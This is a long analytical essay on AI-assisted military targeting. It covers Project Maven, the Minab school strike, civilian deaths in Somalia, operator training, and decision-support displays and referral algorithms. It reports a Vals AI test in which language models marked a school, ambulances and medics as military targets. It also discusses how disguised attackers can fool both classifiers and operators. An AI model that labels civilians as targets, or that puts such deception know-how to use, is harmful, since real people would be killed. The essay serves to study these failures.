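Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than people and even an internet search would have found the school. Albeu's Albanian news report *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* describes a later test of part of that claim by the research company Vals AI. The researchers gave current AI models satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025, one of which showed a playground with children, and asked the models to mark or rank military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked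 the school building as a military target in 69% of the regular tests. Results varied greatly between developers' models.

In Albeu's account, the models worked from recent images, yet one of the strongest still usually chose the school. This is evidence against the idea that a fresh image would have been enough. The nearby base may have led the model to treat the whole area as military, and asking a model to mark military targets also encourages it to find some. But the test does not refute Albergotti's argument, which was about comparing old images with new ones and searching public sources. These general-purpose models also differ from the software that armed forces train to detect objects or changes in images.

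Vals AI also showed the models scenes from a simulated battlefield in eastern Ukraine. Some repeatedly marked civilian vehicles, ambulances or medics treating the wounded as targets, and models failed to treat journalists in press vests and surrendering soldiers as protected. Such people and vehicles are common near fighting and share many cues with legitimate targets. The researchers caution that the study does not measure accuracy in real combat, for which such models are still too slow.

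Nobody has published the same test with human imagery analysts. If one group saw the Minab images with the label "IRGC facility" and another saw them without it, the difference in how many noticed the school would show how much the label affects recognition. If both groups usually noticed the school, the more likely explanation for the strike would be that the reviewers never looked closely.

### What the supervisor never sees

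A system can also hide an alternative interpretation before the supervisor can consider it. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, describes Maven's display as a map of war with white dots. Each dot carries information such as its coordinates, what is there and whether it is friend or foe. A dot gives the result of many earlier judgments. If one analyst thought the site was a base and another thought it might be a school, the map could show "base" just as plainly as if they had agreed.

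Adding reviewers does not solve this if they all see only a summary that leaves out the analyst's note and the recent images. Suppose a reviewer who opens the full file has a 40% chance of noticing that a site is a school. If five reviewers check the file independently, there is about an 8% chance that all five miss the school. With only the summary, none of them can notice it.

The pace of the work makes it less likely that anyone opens the file. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that 50 to 100 people took six months to plan about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, while one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks in the Iran war. If that person worked 12 hours a day, each target got about five minutes. Sankar was promoting his product, and other people presumably reviewed the targets too. But if his comparison is roughly right, far fewer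 people now handle the underlying material closely enough to disagree about it.

Some filtering is unavoidable because Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data, and nobody could read all of it for 1,000 targets. The danger is that filtering leaves out evidence that contradicts the label, which may be only a line or two in a large file. At Minab, an old gap between databases hid the crucial line, and no public evidence suggests that an algorithm removed it. A fully manual process could have missed it too. After the strike, Palantir added automated checks for inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence.

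### A vehicle that only the software noticed

In Syria, by contrast, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026) writes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that most of the surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven's image recognition detected the vehicle about 300 metres away, and the ground commander called in an attack.

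A survivor named Barakat told the broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were going home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

The software correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is correct, the error came afterwards, when someone judged the vehicle to be a threat. A vehicle near a raid on a terrorist leader fits the template of fighters coming to help him, and the commander probably had little time to consider who else might drive through a village at night. Without a record of what the screen showed, we can't tell whether the software also labelled the vehicle hostile or only the commander did.

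Better detection can increase the number of people killed by mistake. If a commander misjudges one civilian vehicle in ten, showing that commander twice as many civilian vehicles doubles the expected number of wrong strikes, even if every detection is correct. The same software might also reveal a truck full of fighters, so this is not an argument against detecting vehicles. But detecting more vehicles gives the people who judge intent more work without giving them new evidence about who is inside.

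### How accurate is Maven at recognising objects?

Military Times, citing Defense Department data, reports that Maven identifies objects correctly roughly 60% of the time. Applying that figure to a strike would require knowing when the test took place, which objects it included, and the terrain and weather. The figure has no bearing on Minab, where the target was a fixed site with known coordinates and planners did not need software to find it.

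An average can also hide much worse results on atypical targets, such as camouflaged vehicles. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. He was describing his own field, not Maven.

Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's article, cites Manson's book as reporting that Maven's first models detected less than 30% of objects correctly in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. This resembles the large drop in new terrain that researchers have found in public tests of radar recognition. The figures are weak evidence of how Maven performs today, because its developers have had years to retrain it.

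### Did civilian deaths rise because of Maven?

Shabibi also looked for an effect across many strikes, using records from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (2026), the version of his article that Airwars published, dates Maven's arrival at Baledogle airbase in Somalia to December 2017. Bot Mutiny gives the article's figures for the two years before Maven arrived and the two years after.

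| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths tripled mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose by about 7 percentage points, but there were so few strikes in the first period that chance could explain the rise. If we treat the strikes as independent, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 17.

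Maven may still have contributed to the larger number of strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets faster. But the rules for strikes changed at nearly the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed the requirement that commanders there have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Lower-ranking officers could also approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The rules changed before December 2017, so the "before" period includes some strikes under the looser rules, which makes the comparison even less clear.

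Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports on an investigation of 884 air operations that linked civilian harm to the rules for authorising strikes. A drone pilot and analyst who served in Somalia in 2018 said there was "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes", according to The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*. Human review seems to have been weak in the years when Maven arrived, so either weak review or Maven could have increased the harm.

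The early models' poor results in new terrain probably don't explain the deaths in Somalia either, because Maven's developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from that country.

Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon rarely reveals which strikes used AI. The Pentagon may not always know. After American aircraft carried out 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria one night in February 2024, an official said that Maven had helped choose targets. Press.lv's *Проект Maven* reports that the military later said it could not tell whether the system had played a part in the strike that killed a 20-year-old Iraqi student. Shabibi fairly concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced civilian harm, but his figures do not show that it increased the harm either. To show that, researchers would need to compare strikes with and without Maven in the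 same months, under the same rules and against similar targets.

They would also need to agree on who was a civilian. The Intercept (2020) reports that by early 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of attacks in Somalia, a total that Airwars disputed. Both were killed near the town of El Buur on 1 April 2018. The next day, the command announced that the strike had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, according to The Intercept (2019). A year later, it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child. A Pentagon investigation found that those involved had followed standard procedures (Pulitzer Center, 2023). For a year, the official record counted the strike as a correct identification, so anyone using that record to learn from mistakes would have missed this one.

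## Can training make operators notice atypical targets?

An operator may let a disguised drone through because they have seen too few unusual drones, put too little weight on the cue that distinguishes them, never thought of a second explanation, or trusted the software's label too much. Trainers have a method for each problem: varied examples, drills on look-alikes, practice in questioning a first assessment, and practice with software that sometimes fails. In tests, the questioning method made serving officers better at finding evidence against an assessment, but it is less clear that it made them better at identifying atypical targets.

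### Questioning a first assessment

*Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) describes a course for naval officers who must decide whether an unidentified aircraft or ship intends to attack. The researchers based the course on interviews about nine real incidents, which they examined for differences between more and less experienced officers. They accept that experienced officers usually recognise a situation at once, and the course adds a routine for checking that recognition.

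One incident they teach took place in the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya. An aircraft appeared on radar close to a US ship, flew towards it at the speed of a military plane and did not answer the radio. After two miles it began to circle. The tactical action officer suspected an attack. The routine breaks down the reasoning that followed:

1. State the assessment and build a story around it. If the aircraft was hostile, it had left a Libyan base, stayed low to avoid detection and planned to strike before the ship was ready.
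2. List the evidence that conflicts with the story. An attacker would have kept coming, but this aircraft was circling and sending out no radar signals.
3. Find an assumption that explains the conflict away. Perhaps the pilot had come to attack and his radar had broken. That accounts for both facts, but a pilot without radar would hardly circle in plain view of a warship.
4. Construct an alternative and test it in the same way. The captain thought this was a friendly aircraft with a broken radio, flying the triangle that tells a battle group one of its own is returning. The track was a poor triangle, so he had to assume that the pilot was flying it badly.
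5. Decide whether time allows more checking, and prepare to be wrong. The captain judged the aircraft friendly but kept watching it and readied his weapons.

The captain was right. Neither story fitted all the evidence, and he chose the one with the more believable assumptions.

When officers cannot think of an alternative, the instructor tells them that an imaginary, infallible crystal ball has shown their conclusion to be false, although all the evidence is true, and asks them to explain how that could be. The instructor then rules out their explanation and asks for another. In one exercise, two Iranian F-4 fighters circle in daylight and repeatedly lock their fire-control radar on a US cruiser. Trainees told that the fighters are hostile suggest that the aircraft are distracting the ship from another attacker or waiting for others to join them. Trainees told that the fighters are harmless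 suggest a radar test, a broken radio or harassment. The crew can then look for evidence of some of these possibilities, such as a second group of aircraft.

The third step could easily make matters worse, because an officer who stopped there would only have found a better defence for a mistake. Participants in the Navy's threat-assessment studies also explained away odd values and kept their original template. The course tries to prevent this by having officers judge how far they have stretched a story and compare it with another.

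The course also teaches officers when not to use the routine. They should normally act at once unless there is time to delay, a mistake would have serious consequences, and the situation is unusual or doesn't make sense. The last condition is a problem when a target is disguised. The drone in the earlier example looks ordinary, so an officer following this rule might never start to question it.

### What changed in the naval tests

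Cohen and colleagues tested the course at two Navy schools. Officers watched a simulated air and sea picture, each working alone, and the researchers paused it three times to ask about one track. The officers had to assess its intent, suggest alternatives, and list and explain evidence against an assessment. In Newport, the control group heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed their jobs instead of taking the course.

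| | Newport | Monterey |
|---|---|---|
| Officers | 40 trained, 20 controls | 35 trained, no controls |
| Training | 90 minutes, on the same day as the tests | 4 hours, within five sessions over two weeks |
| Conflicting items listed per pause | 1.4 trained, 0.9 controls | 1.6 before, 2.6 after |
| Alternatives suggested per pause | 3.6 trained, 3.3 controls (not significant) | 2.7 before, 3.8 after |
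| Agreement with the expert, first scenario | 77% trained, 43% controls | 60% before, 81% after |
| Agreement with the expert, second scenario | No effect | No effect |

The gains look larger in Monterey, but that study had no control group, so some of them may have come from answering the same kind of questions a second time. Newport is the better comparison, and the trained officers there found about half an item more per pause. The researchers had asked everyone to list conflicting evidence, so the result shows that training helps officers do this on request, which is easier than remembering to do it during a busy watch.

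The expert was the retired officer who designed the scenarios, so "accuracy" means agreeing with him. In Monterey, the improvement was statistically significant at only one of the three pauses. In Newport, each officer took one of the two scenarios after training, so the 77% and 43% probably come from about 20 trained officers and 10 controls.

The Newport scenario that showed an improvement involved an approaching contact that was either taking part in a rescue or using the rescue as cover for an attack. Controls more often judged it hostile, while trained officers were more inclined to offer help, as the expert was. The differences in proposed actions fell just short of significance. If the effect is real, training reduced false alarms in this scenario. But if the contact had been an attacker, it would have been the kind of atypical target that operators miss, and the same shift towards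 trust would have been a mistake. A fairer test would use two versions of the scenario that differed in a few cues, one with a real rescue and one with a false one.

Trained officers also agreed with one another more, which Cohen and colleagues treat as another sign of accuracy. A second officer's agreement about a target is a useful check only if it comes from the evidence. Officers who have all learned the same way to build a story in which a target is hostile may also overlook the same attacker.

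Hours of practice in doubting themselves did not make officers indecisive. The gap in confidence between an officer's first and second choice grew slightly, though not significantly, in both studies. Cohen, Freeman and colleagues report in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment* that a version for Army officers did not reduce confidence or make officers oversensitive to new information. These results are only partly reassuring, because accuracy improved in just half of the naval scenarios, and confidence should not rise where accuracy stays the same.

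### Do the gains carry over and last?

*The effects of critical thinking instruction on training complex decision making* reports two Dutch field studies with better comparison groups. In both studies, everyone worked through the same exercises, but only half received critical-thinking instruction, so any difference between the groups came from the instruction, not extra practice. In the first study, the instructed group made better decisions during both training and the final test. In the second, which used more realistic simulations, the benefit appeared specifically on problems participants had not trained for.

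This is the most encouraging result for atypical targets, since nobody can practise on every disguise. *Training critical thinking for tactical command* reports a similar comparison among military commanders and their teams. Those who received the instruction argued their assessments better and made more and better contingency plans, and team members explained their view of the situation to one another more readily. The two publications describe such similar designs that they may partly cover the same studies, so they should not count as fully independent support. An untrained problem also may not involve an atypical target, since a new situation can consist of ordinary objects.

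There is little evidence on how long the benefit lasts. Cohen and colleagues tested the Newport officers on the day of their training and the Monterey officers in the last of their five sessions. An officer may not meet a deceptive track until years after the course, following hundreds of watches in which the first assessment was nearly always right. Retesting officers after six months at sea, without telling them beforehand that the test concerned critical thinking, would give much better evidence.

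### Varied examples

A course can also change which objects an operator remembers. In the earlier calculation, an operator who remembered one disguised attacker among 100 drones had a 3.4% chance of answering "hostile" to the next disguised attacker. Adding 20 more such attackers in training would raise this to about 39%, if the operator remembered every example. One memorable lecture on an unusual case is therefore unlikely to be enough.

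The order of practice matters too. Helsdingen, van Gog and van Merriënboer (2011), in *The Effects of Practice Schedule and Critical Thinking Prompts on Learning*, compared people who practised different versions of a judgment task in random order with people who practised in blocks, one version at a time. Critical thinking prompts after each case significantly improved the random-order group's results on new problems, while prompts before each case helped the blocked group a little. Perhaps people who cannot predict the next case have to work out what kind it is, and then learn more from looking back at how they did so.

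An air-defence instructor could apply this by mixing airliners, returning jets and attackers, and asking the trainee after each one which cue had nearly misled them. Helsdingen and colleagues varied the order of the cases and the timing of the prompts, but they did not compare standard examples with borderline ones, so their experiment does not show that borderline examples teach people more.

Course time also limits how many kinds of target trainees can see. Shaya's network did no better when the same number of training images covered more angles. People may generalise better than the network, but an instructor with two hours must still choose between showing more kinds of target and giving more practice on each.

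### Drills on look-alikes

In armoured-vehicle recognition, an instructor can show two similar vehicles side by side and have trainees name the feature that separates them. Under the similarity rule, this shifts weight to that feature. Suppose a drill on returning drones and disguised attackers leads our operator to raise the weight of the radio signal from 0.2 to 0.6. The table shows how often the operator would then answer "hostile", assuming no bias towards either class.

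| Approaching drone | Before the drill | After the drill |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker that differs from a returning drone only in its radio signal | 5% | 73% |
| Returning drone with a faulty radio | 5% | 73% |
| Attacker that copies the radio signal and size, but not the speed, altitude or route | 73% | 12% |

The drill helps the operator catch most of the attackers it was designed for, but it also makes the operator treat most of the base's own drones with faulty radios as hostile, because the two groups have identical cues. With the earlier mix of 77 friendly drones and 23 attackers, the operator would catch about 17 attackers instead of one, but would call 56 friendly drones hostile instead of four. To teach the operator to tell the groups apart, the drill has to add another cue, such as whether a drone is due back.

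The last row may show the bigger danger, because an enemy who learns about the drill can copy the radio signal. These numbers come from the model rather than from tests on people. Neither the naval experiments nor the Patriot research tested drills of this kind, so they provide no evidence of how large the benefit is, how long it lasts or whether the loss on a new disguise is as severe as the model predicts.

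### Patriot training after the shootdowns

The US Army had a strong reason to change its training after Patriot batteries destroyed two allied jets in 2003. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes what the Army did. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot on and off since the late 1970s and led the Army's effort to improve operators' vigilance after the shootdowns.

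The Army's board of inquiry criticised the pre-war training for "rote drills" that left little room for critical thinking. According to Hawley, the most important change afterwards was that the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It increased oversight of decisions to fire and added incidents like those of 2003 to its training. Instructors now encourage trainees to question the system and show them how to confirm or reject its classification of a track.

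Hawley doubts that this was enough. Courses did not become much longer, and most of the new material went into an old curriculum. Operators still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. During operational tests of new Patriot software, crews continued to have incidents like those of 2003, especially when something unexpected happened that they had not trained for.

If Hawley is right, the crews had learned about particular accidents without becoming much better at handling surprises. But he gives no counts, so we can't tell whether the incidents became rarer. He had also argued with the Army about this for years, and had warned about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992, so he is unusually well informed but not a neutral source.

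More fundamentally, he doubts that any course can prepare someone to watch a nearly autonomous system for hours and then intervene correctly within a minute. He thinks that people are poor at this job and that the extreme situations in which it matters are hard to simulate. He still recommends training on "tough cases", which should help attentive operators more than inattentive ones.

Practice with failing software is meant to help with that second problem. The review by Lyell and Coiera found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems, which is a reason to let trainees see the software fail. The choice of failures probably matters, because trainees who see random failures may learn to distrust the software everywhere and reject correct labels, while those who see it fail on the objects it really confuses can learn when to check it. Hawley does not compare Patriot crews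 who trained with and without such failures.

### What Patriot soldiers thought they lacked

In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019), 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators discussed eight problems and ranked them from 1 (least harmful to a mission) to 8 (most harmful). An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, with an average of 6.9. Track identification averaged 3.8 and automation bias 3.0.

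Most of the soldiers said that Army training had stressed the dangers of automation bias so heavily that they would not simply accept the system's recommendation to fire. They also saw little difficulty in identifying tracks if they followed procedure. The specialist warrant officers worried more about automation bias, but the groups were too small for a meaningful comparison.

The low rankings could mean that the new training had worked, or that operators don't notice when they and the software are both wrong. Following the procedure will not help if an atypical target passes every check in it. Interviews cannot settle which explanation is right, but Hawley's account of the software tests suggests the second, at least for unfamiliar situations.

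Drzymala and colleagues conclude that automation bias often comes from missing knowledge. An operator who doesn't know how a radar fault changes the display has no reason to question what it shows. They therefore propose teaching soldiers why the system behaves as it does, as well as which buttons to press. Their six other proposals include standard measures of supervisory skill, better teamwork training, and practice in one another's roles before deployment. They did not test any of the seven. They note that soldiers can hardly practise long-term vigilance at home, because their 12- to 24-hour shifts usually begin only once they deploy.

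### Army trust and Navy scepticism

If training in scepticism works, the Navy should have had fewer problems than the Army. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the two services use very similar air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both can identify tracks automatically, recommend targets and, in their most automatic mode, fire unless a person stops them.

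Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and its crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in its semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong label. The Navy preferred human decisions. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned them that the IFF equipment might well be faulty.

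The same manual told crews to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get a correct IFF reply. Sailors thus learned that silence could mean broken equipment, but also that they should treat it as hostile under time pressure, when they would most need caution.

The researchers conclude that neither approach removes the risk. The Navy's preference for human decisions did not prevent the Vincennes shootdown or the loss of the jet that Gettysburg hit a month after the paper appeared.

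The comparison cannot show which service trains its operators better. Patriot crews had to prepare for ballistic missiles, which leave operators less time to decide, and the two services encountered different air traffic. To isolate the effect of training, the services would need to put Army-trained and Navy-trained crews through the same scenarios on the same equipment.

### What training can cost

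Building and testing a second story takes time. Cohen and colleagues did not measure how much, because they paused the scenarios while officers answered. Under their own rule, the crew that fired on the Tornado should have acted at once if waiting was too risky. The course might still have helped the crew judge how long they had. Less experienced officers often think time has run out as soon as they are within the manual's range for the enemy's weapon. More experienced officers consider the range at which this enemy has fired in the past and what the attacker would have to do before firing.

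Training that makes crews more suspicious can cause many more false alarms, even when it helps them catch attackers. If a crew meets 999 harmless tracks for every hostile one, and training raises the share of harmless tracks the crew calls hostile from 1% to 2%, that adds about ten false alarms per attacker. The naval course used scenarios with fewer tracks than usual and more uncertainty about their intent, so it could not show what trained officers would do during weeks of ordinary traffic.

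Training can also leave people with an outdated template. The course taught officers to ask whether a contact was a sensible choice of weapon for an attack on their ship. In the interviews, several officers had wondered why anyone would send a gunboat, helicopter or light aircraft against an Aegis cruiser, and the course treated a poor choice of weapon as evidence against hostile intent, though not as proof. Since then, cheap, slow drones have killed people at Tower 22 and in Tel Aviv. Adding those attacks to the course will help crews recognise similar drones, but the next attacker may use something else. To find out whether trainees have learned to question a template or have only acquired a newer one, the instructor has to test them on kinds of target deliberately left out of the course.

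## Can displays, algorithms and engagement rules prevent these errors?

An operator who has learned what to check may still forget to do it on a busy watch, so designers have tried to build the checks into the display, the software or the rules for firing. As with training, a change that works on ordinary objects may not help much with disguised ones.

### The Navy's evidence display

The US Navy began its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme after the Vincennes shootdown. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the display the programme produced for a ship's captain and tactical action officer. In earlier simulations, officers had mixed up track numbers and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The new display presented the ship's existing data so that officers had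 less to remember, and left the decision to them.

Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, explain what each part of the screen was for. These parts matter most for identification:

- The track history plotted an aircraft's altitude and range over time, with the reach of its likely weapons and of the ship's own.
- The comparison with norms took eight properties of the aircraft and used colours to show whether each fitted the typical values for a threat or a non-threat, did not fit, or was unknown.
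- The basis for assessment listed the evidence for and against an identity, and the assumptions an officer had to make to accept it.

The list of assumptions could prompt officers to look for new evidence. For example, if calling a track a threat means assuming that it carries a weapon, they can send a friendly aircraft to check.

The track history might have helped on Vincennes, where the captain heard reports that a climbing airliner was descending. But if someone had called up the airliner's old track number, which by then belonged to another aircraft, the display would have shown the other aircraft's descent instead.

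The comparison with norms repeats the matching that operators already do. It would colour the disguised drone in the earlier example as a fit for "returning drone" on four of its five cues. The evidence list is more useful because it shows the radio signal separately as evidence against that label, though the officer must still decide how much weight to give that one item.

*Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System* (Rummel, 1995) describes an earlier design for the comparison, which plotted altitude against speed and outlined the usual area for each type of aircraft. If a track lies where two areas overlap, the officer can see that altitude and speed are not enough to identify it.

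Eight experienced command teams tried a version of the display in a simulator. Each team worked through four peacekeeping scenarios, two with the display added to its usual screens and two without. The scenarios included a great many tracks, some of them highly ambiguous.

| Measure | Result with the display |
|---|---|
| Critical tracks the team named when asked | More early and midway through the scenario, no difference late |
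| Defensive actions against imminent threats | More taken in time |
| Warnings and aiming of fire-control radar | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Fewer per minute |
| Officers' rating of its usefulness | 5.97 out of 7 |

None of these measures counts wrong identifications. A team can notice an important track sooner and still mistake an airliner for a fighter. The officers rated the evidence list highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but that was their opinion after a few hours of use.

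The test also could not separate the effects of the display's parts. Officers looked mostly at the top half of the screen, which held current data, the track history and a guide to planned responses. The evidence list was lower down. The officers disliked the comparison with norms and did not use it as intended, so the designers dropped it from the next version.

The result for defensive actions may be less reliable because Morrison and colleagues scored those actions with a modified team-performance index. Johnston, Paris and Smith later wrote in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that getting raters to agree when scoring with a version of this index had been a major challenge.

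Johnston and colleagues planned a larger test comparing eight six-person teams that had both the display and training with eight that had neither. The training included material adapted from the critical-thinking course. Such a test can show whether the display and training help when combined, but not which of them was responsible for any improvement.

### Seven guidelines for a threat display

Liebhaber and Feher proposed a window that would improve on the evidence list, drawing on their studies of how operators judge threats and on officers' comments.

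| Guideline | Reason |
|---|---|
| Open a window near the track when the operator selects it | Officers preferred this to the standard readout |
| Show the threat graphically as high, medium or low | A number suggests precision that a subjective rating lacks |
| Show how the rating has changed over time | A history helps the operator build a coherent story |
| List every cue and its value | Operators can check the data and may rely less on a few cues |
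| Put the most important cues first | The order suits the way operators already work |
| Show how much each cue raises or lowers the rating | Operators can see when an early cue counts for little |
| Keep a separate list of tracks in order of priority | Operators can find urgent tracks at a glance |

Putting familiar cues first may strengthen the habit of checking only the first few. Liebhaber and Feher recognised this and added bars beside the cues, so that a long bar far down the list would stand out. Their window also shows an aircraft's earlier track numbers, which might expose a mix-up like the one researchers suspect happened on Vincennes.

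The threat rating is a weak check on the operator. Liebhaber and Feher designed its algorithm to follow experienced officers' reasoning and wanted its priority list to match the lists people make. The more closely it matches people's judgments, the more often the software and the operator will underrate the same aircraft. The operator can still see the raw values and disagree with the rating, but has less reason to when the rating confirms a first impression.

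The researchers expected the window to reduce both misses and false alarms. Officers had commented on the design, but the researchers wrote that it still needed a usability study.

### An "unknown" output

The simplest remedy for software that mislabels objects outside its list of classes is to have it label an object "unknown" when the highest class score is low or the object differs too much from every known class.

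In the earlier examples, the drone that resembled neither known class still scored 73% for "harmless", so a test that rejects scores below 70% would accept it. Its distance from "returning drone" was 0.8, so a test that rejects distances above 0.5 would reject it. The disguised attacker is only 0.2 from "returning drone" and passes both tests. Lowering the distance limit to 0.1 would reject the attacker, but also every returning drone with a faulty radio.

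Rejections also create work for operators. The radar classifier that Novak and colleagues tested rejected 15% of images showing a listed tank with added fuel drums, even when it used its most detailed images. If software rejected 15% of 1,000 vehicles and an operator needed 12 seconds to check each rejection, this would add half an hour of work.

An "unknown" label also leaves someone to decide what to do. Gettysburg's crew mistook unknown jets for missiles, while at Ramon airport no alarm sounded because there was no hostile label. A crew therefore needs a set response to "unknown", such as sounding a siren and checking with another sensor. Without a set response, the label may only replace the software's mistakes with the crew's, or delay the response to an attacker.

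People can also be reluctant to use a middle category. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) asked 35 people, most of them students, to classify simulated vessels without AI help. A vessel with up to two suspicious features counted as friendly, one with three or four as uncertain, and one with five to seven as suspect. Each 12-minute scenario had 30 vessels.

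Participants classified about 81% of the vessels correctly, and when they were wrong, they tended to choose a less threatening class. In the three main scenarios, they recognised at least 95% of the friendly vessels, 71% to 83% of the uncertain ones and 60% to 75% of the suspect ones. The researchers describe "uncertain" as the class people most often misjudged, but in two of the three scenarios participants recognised a smaller share of the suspect vessels than of the uncertain ones. The vessels' features changed twice during each scenario, so some errors may have come from participants not checking the vessels again.

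Accuracy was highest, at 85%, in a scenario where the story had hostile vessels posing as part of a rescue operation. This is not evidence that people see through a disguise, because the disguise was only in the story and participants still had to count suspicious features by the same rule as in the other scenarios.

### Better estimates of confidence

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the labels are right. For example, 95% of the objects that get a score of 95% should be labeled correctly. A calibrated score would be more informative to an operator than one calculated as if every class were equally common.

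Confidence scores can be calibrated on average and still be wrong for an atypical group. Suppose the software labels 1,000 vehicles "civilian" with 95% confidence, and 950 of the labels are correct. If 960 of the vehicles are ordinary and 940 of those are labeled correctly, only 10 of the other 40 are. The score is calibrated across all 1,000 vehicles, but a label in the small group has only a 25% chance of being correct. A common correction adjusts every score with the same formula and keeps their order, so it does not move these vehicles higher on a list of doubtful cases.

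Showing operators the software's uncertainty might help them in cases where its confidence is low. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* proposes a way to test this with aided target recognition in a simulated operation.

Another approach addresses systematic misclassification directly by training a second model to predict when the first will be wrong. Schulze and colleagues plan to add a system called Cognitive Shadow to their vessel task. The system learns to imitate experts' decisions, and a newer component looks for patterns in the system's errors and estimates how reliable it is in a given situation.

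The second model can learn such patterns only from errors that somebody has discovered. If a disguised attacker passed unnoticed, the records would show it as correctly classified "harmless". A system that imitates experts may also learn their mistakes. The 2026 study tested people without the system, so it does not yet show whether the reliability estimates work or whether people use them well.

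### Referring doubtful cases to a person

If an operator cannot examine everything, the software can decide some cases and refer others. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, developed a rule for this that allows for people making more errors when they have more to do. For each object, it calculates:

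gain from referral = expected cost if the software decides − expected cost if the person decides

The person's expected cost depends on how many objects they receive, so the method tries each possible workload. For each one, it selects the objects with the largest gains at that workload. It then chooses the workload with the largest total gain.

In the experiment, participants lost 12 points for a miss and 8 for a false alarm. A person who followed the supplied guide correctly would catch 87% of the hostile objects and wrongly flag 4.6% of the harmless ones. The table applies those rates to three objects.

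| Software's estimate that the object is hostile | Cost if software decides | Cost if person decides | Gain from referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.80 | 0.84 | 3.96 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 0.5% | 0.06 | 0.37 | −0.31 |

The method refers the first object to the operator, would refer the second only if the operator had time to spare, and leaves the third to the software. The disguised drone got estimates of 5% and 0.5% in the earlier examples, so the method would put it at the bottom of the queue or never refer it. The method works as designed, but it relies on the software's estimate, which is wrong for this drone.

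Kaza and colleagues tested the method in two experiments with members of the public. Participants classified objects on a simulated radar screen in two-minute rounds, taking roughly 9 to 15 seconds per object. The first experiment measured how error rates changed with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects per round. The analysis included 18 of the 28 participants and left out those who finished less than 55% of the work. A simple model in which people classify ten objects and the system guesses the rest came fairly close to the measured error rates. Overload therefore seems to have caused errors mainly because participants did not get through all the objects.

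In the second experiment, which had 14 usable participants, the software processed objects in batches of 30. From each batch it referred either seven objects chosen at random or a number set by the new method, rarely more than nine. The new method had a lower cost, and the difference was too consistent to be due to chance (p = 1.6 × 10⁻¹²). But random referral is easy to beat. Referring the objects with the most doubtful scores, without calculating workload, would have been a harder comparison.

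The researchers also found in simulations that sending a fixed number of well-chosen cases did almost as well as varying the number. A fixed number may be the better choice in practice, since sudden changes in workload can tire people.

The theory assumes that, once we know whether an object is hostile or harmless, the person's observation of it is independent of the software's. A disguise that works on both breaks this assumption, and the experiment did not test this separately. Participants followed a written guide, so they had little need for templates of their own. They also had an advantage over the software, which used a simplified version of the guide that combined cases the full guide kept apart. Part of the benefit of referral therefore came from additional evidence.

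### Who looks first, and at what

An alternative to referral is to have the person judge every object before seeing the software's label. This keeps a wrong label from changing a correct answer, but in the earlier example of 1,000 hostile vehicles, the person and the software would still both miss 64 atypical vehicles.

Having a person judge first is not enough if they can then change their answer. In drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, participants answered first but reversed more than half their answers when the robot disagreed. The system would have to record the first answer and send disagreements to another check. Judging every object first also takes longer: at 12 seconds each, a person needs six minutes for 30 objects, but less than two if they judge only nine referrals.

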